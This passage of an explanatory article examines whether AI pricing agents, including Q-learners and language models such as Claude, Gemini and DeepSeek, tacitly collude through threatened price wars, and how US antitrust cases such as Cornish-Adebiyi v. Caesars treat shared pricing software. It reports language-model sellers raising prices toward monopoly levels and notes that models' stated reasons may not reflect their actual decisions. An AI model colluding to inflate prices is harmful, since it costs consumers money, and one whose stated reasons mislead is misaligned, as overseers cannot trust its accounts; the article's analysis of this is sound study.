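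In a second test, the experimenter could reduce a firm's sales by the same amount while leaving its rivals' prices unchanged. If the firm cuts its price just as much, it is reacting to lower profits rather than punishing a rival.

Hiding rivals' prices would be a less conclusive test, because a firm can often infer from a fall in its own sales that a rival has undercut it. Replacing one firm with a program that searches for a best response to the others would be more informative. If that program can profit by permanently undercutting the others, no effective threat was keeping the price high.

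Calvano and colleagues' Q-learners punished price cuts and then returned to the high price, which is evidence for threats. The evidence from Lee's agents is less clear. In the first 30 periods, three of the four models answered more than half of fresh undercuts, but after that they answered fewer than a third. The firms may learn from the early price cuts to avoid a price war, and the 20-period table may later no longer show those cuts. Lee didn't vary the length of the table, so this explanation remains untested.

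The undercuts in Lee's data also arose naturally, and many may have been too small to be worth responding to. In the later periods, Gemini was within two cents of the rival after 48% of fresh undercuts but had lowered its price after only 22%. So in at least a quarter of cases, the gap must have been tiny or the rival must have raised its price again. Firms could also have retaliated more than one period later, which Lee's measure doesn't capture.

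An agent may also keep its price high because it expects a price war that its rivals would never start. This belief can keep prices high even if no rival has a punishment state, and as long as no agent undercuts by much, none will discover that the belief is wrong. DeepSeek's notes mentioned price wars in 53% of periods and Gemini's in 26%, but notes are weak evidence of what an agent believes, because a model's stated reasons may not be the ones that determined its choice.

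### What antitrust law can reach

US price-fixing law targets agreements. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) explains that regulators have traditionally looked for explicit collusion, such as a secret meeting. When four firms each independently adopt a two-state pricing machine, their prices rise together without any meeting.

Similar prices aren't enough to prove an agreement. A court brief by the International Center for Law & Economics quotes the Supreme Court's 2007 decision in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly*, which says that parallel conduct may be consistent with a conspiracy but is just as consistent with independent, competitive business strategy. Evidence of punishment would show that firms respond to one another, but they also do that when they collude tacitly, without an agreement. The written price floors in Anthropic's experiment would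 make an agreement much easier to prove.

Price data can also mislead about which firm is responsible for collusion. Lee points out that a rule targeting the firm that raised the price would have singled out Gemini, which gained less than the partners it colluded with, and that targeting the firm that profited most would have singled out one that mainly followed.

Shared pricing software is different because it visibly links the sellers. On July 29, 2026, the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit ruled in *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment* that hotel guests could proceed with a lawsuit against several Atlantic City casino-hotels. According to Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026), the Third Circuit was the first federal appeals court to let such a claim survive a motion to dismiss.

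The guests allege that each hotel continuously sent private data on its prices and occupancy to software from Cendyn. The software combined this with competitors' data and suggested room rates, which the hotels accepted 90% of the time. Lawyers call such an arrangement a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, with the software company as the hub and the hotels as the spokes. A lower court had dismissed the case in 2024 because it saw no "rim", an agreement connecting the hotels to one another.

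Paul, Weiss' *Third Circuit Revives Algorithmic Pricing Antitrust Claims Against Casino-Hotels* (2026) explains why the appeals court disagreed. The guests allege that the hotels all handed pricing over to the same software, and that room rates rose by $15 to $60 while occupancy fell. Leaving rooms empty is odd for a casino, which makes money when its guests gamble, but it makes sense if each hotel expects the others not to lower their rates. The hotels could override the software's suggestions, but the court held that this didn't rule out an agreement. It also said that using pricing algorithms is not inherently wrong. The court ruled only on the allegations, which the guests still have to prove.

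In August 2025, the Ninth Circuit had upheld the dismissal of a similar case about the same software in Las Vegas, *Gibson v. Cendyn*. Goerlich, Powell and colleagues (2026), in *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Casino-Hotels*, see a potential conflict between the two courts. Mayer Brown's *Algorithmic Price-Fixing After Cornish-Adebiyi* (2026) suggests the rulings may be compatible, because only the Atlantic City guests alleged that the software pooled competitors' private data. The Las Vegas plaintiffs also abandoned their hub-and-spoke claim on appeal, after the lower court dismissed it.

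Under the alleged arrangement, one machine chooses several players' moves using information the customers don't have, so the hotels wouldn't need the huge memory that separate automata need to coordinate in secret. Sellers who separately rent the same public language model fall between these two cases. They share a decision-maker in a sense, and four copies of Claude or Gemini raised profits most of the way to the monopoly level in Lee's market. But if each copy has access only to public prices and its own firm's results, the sellers lack the pooled private data that was central to the Atlantic City case.
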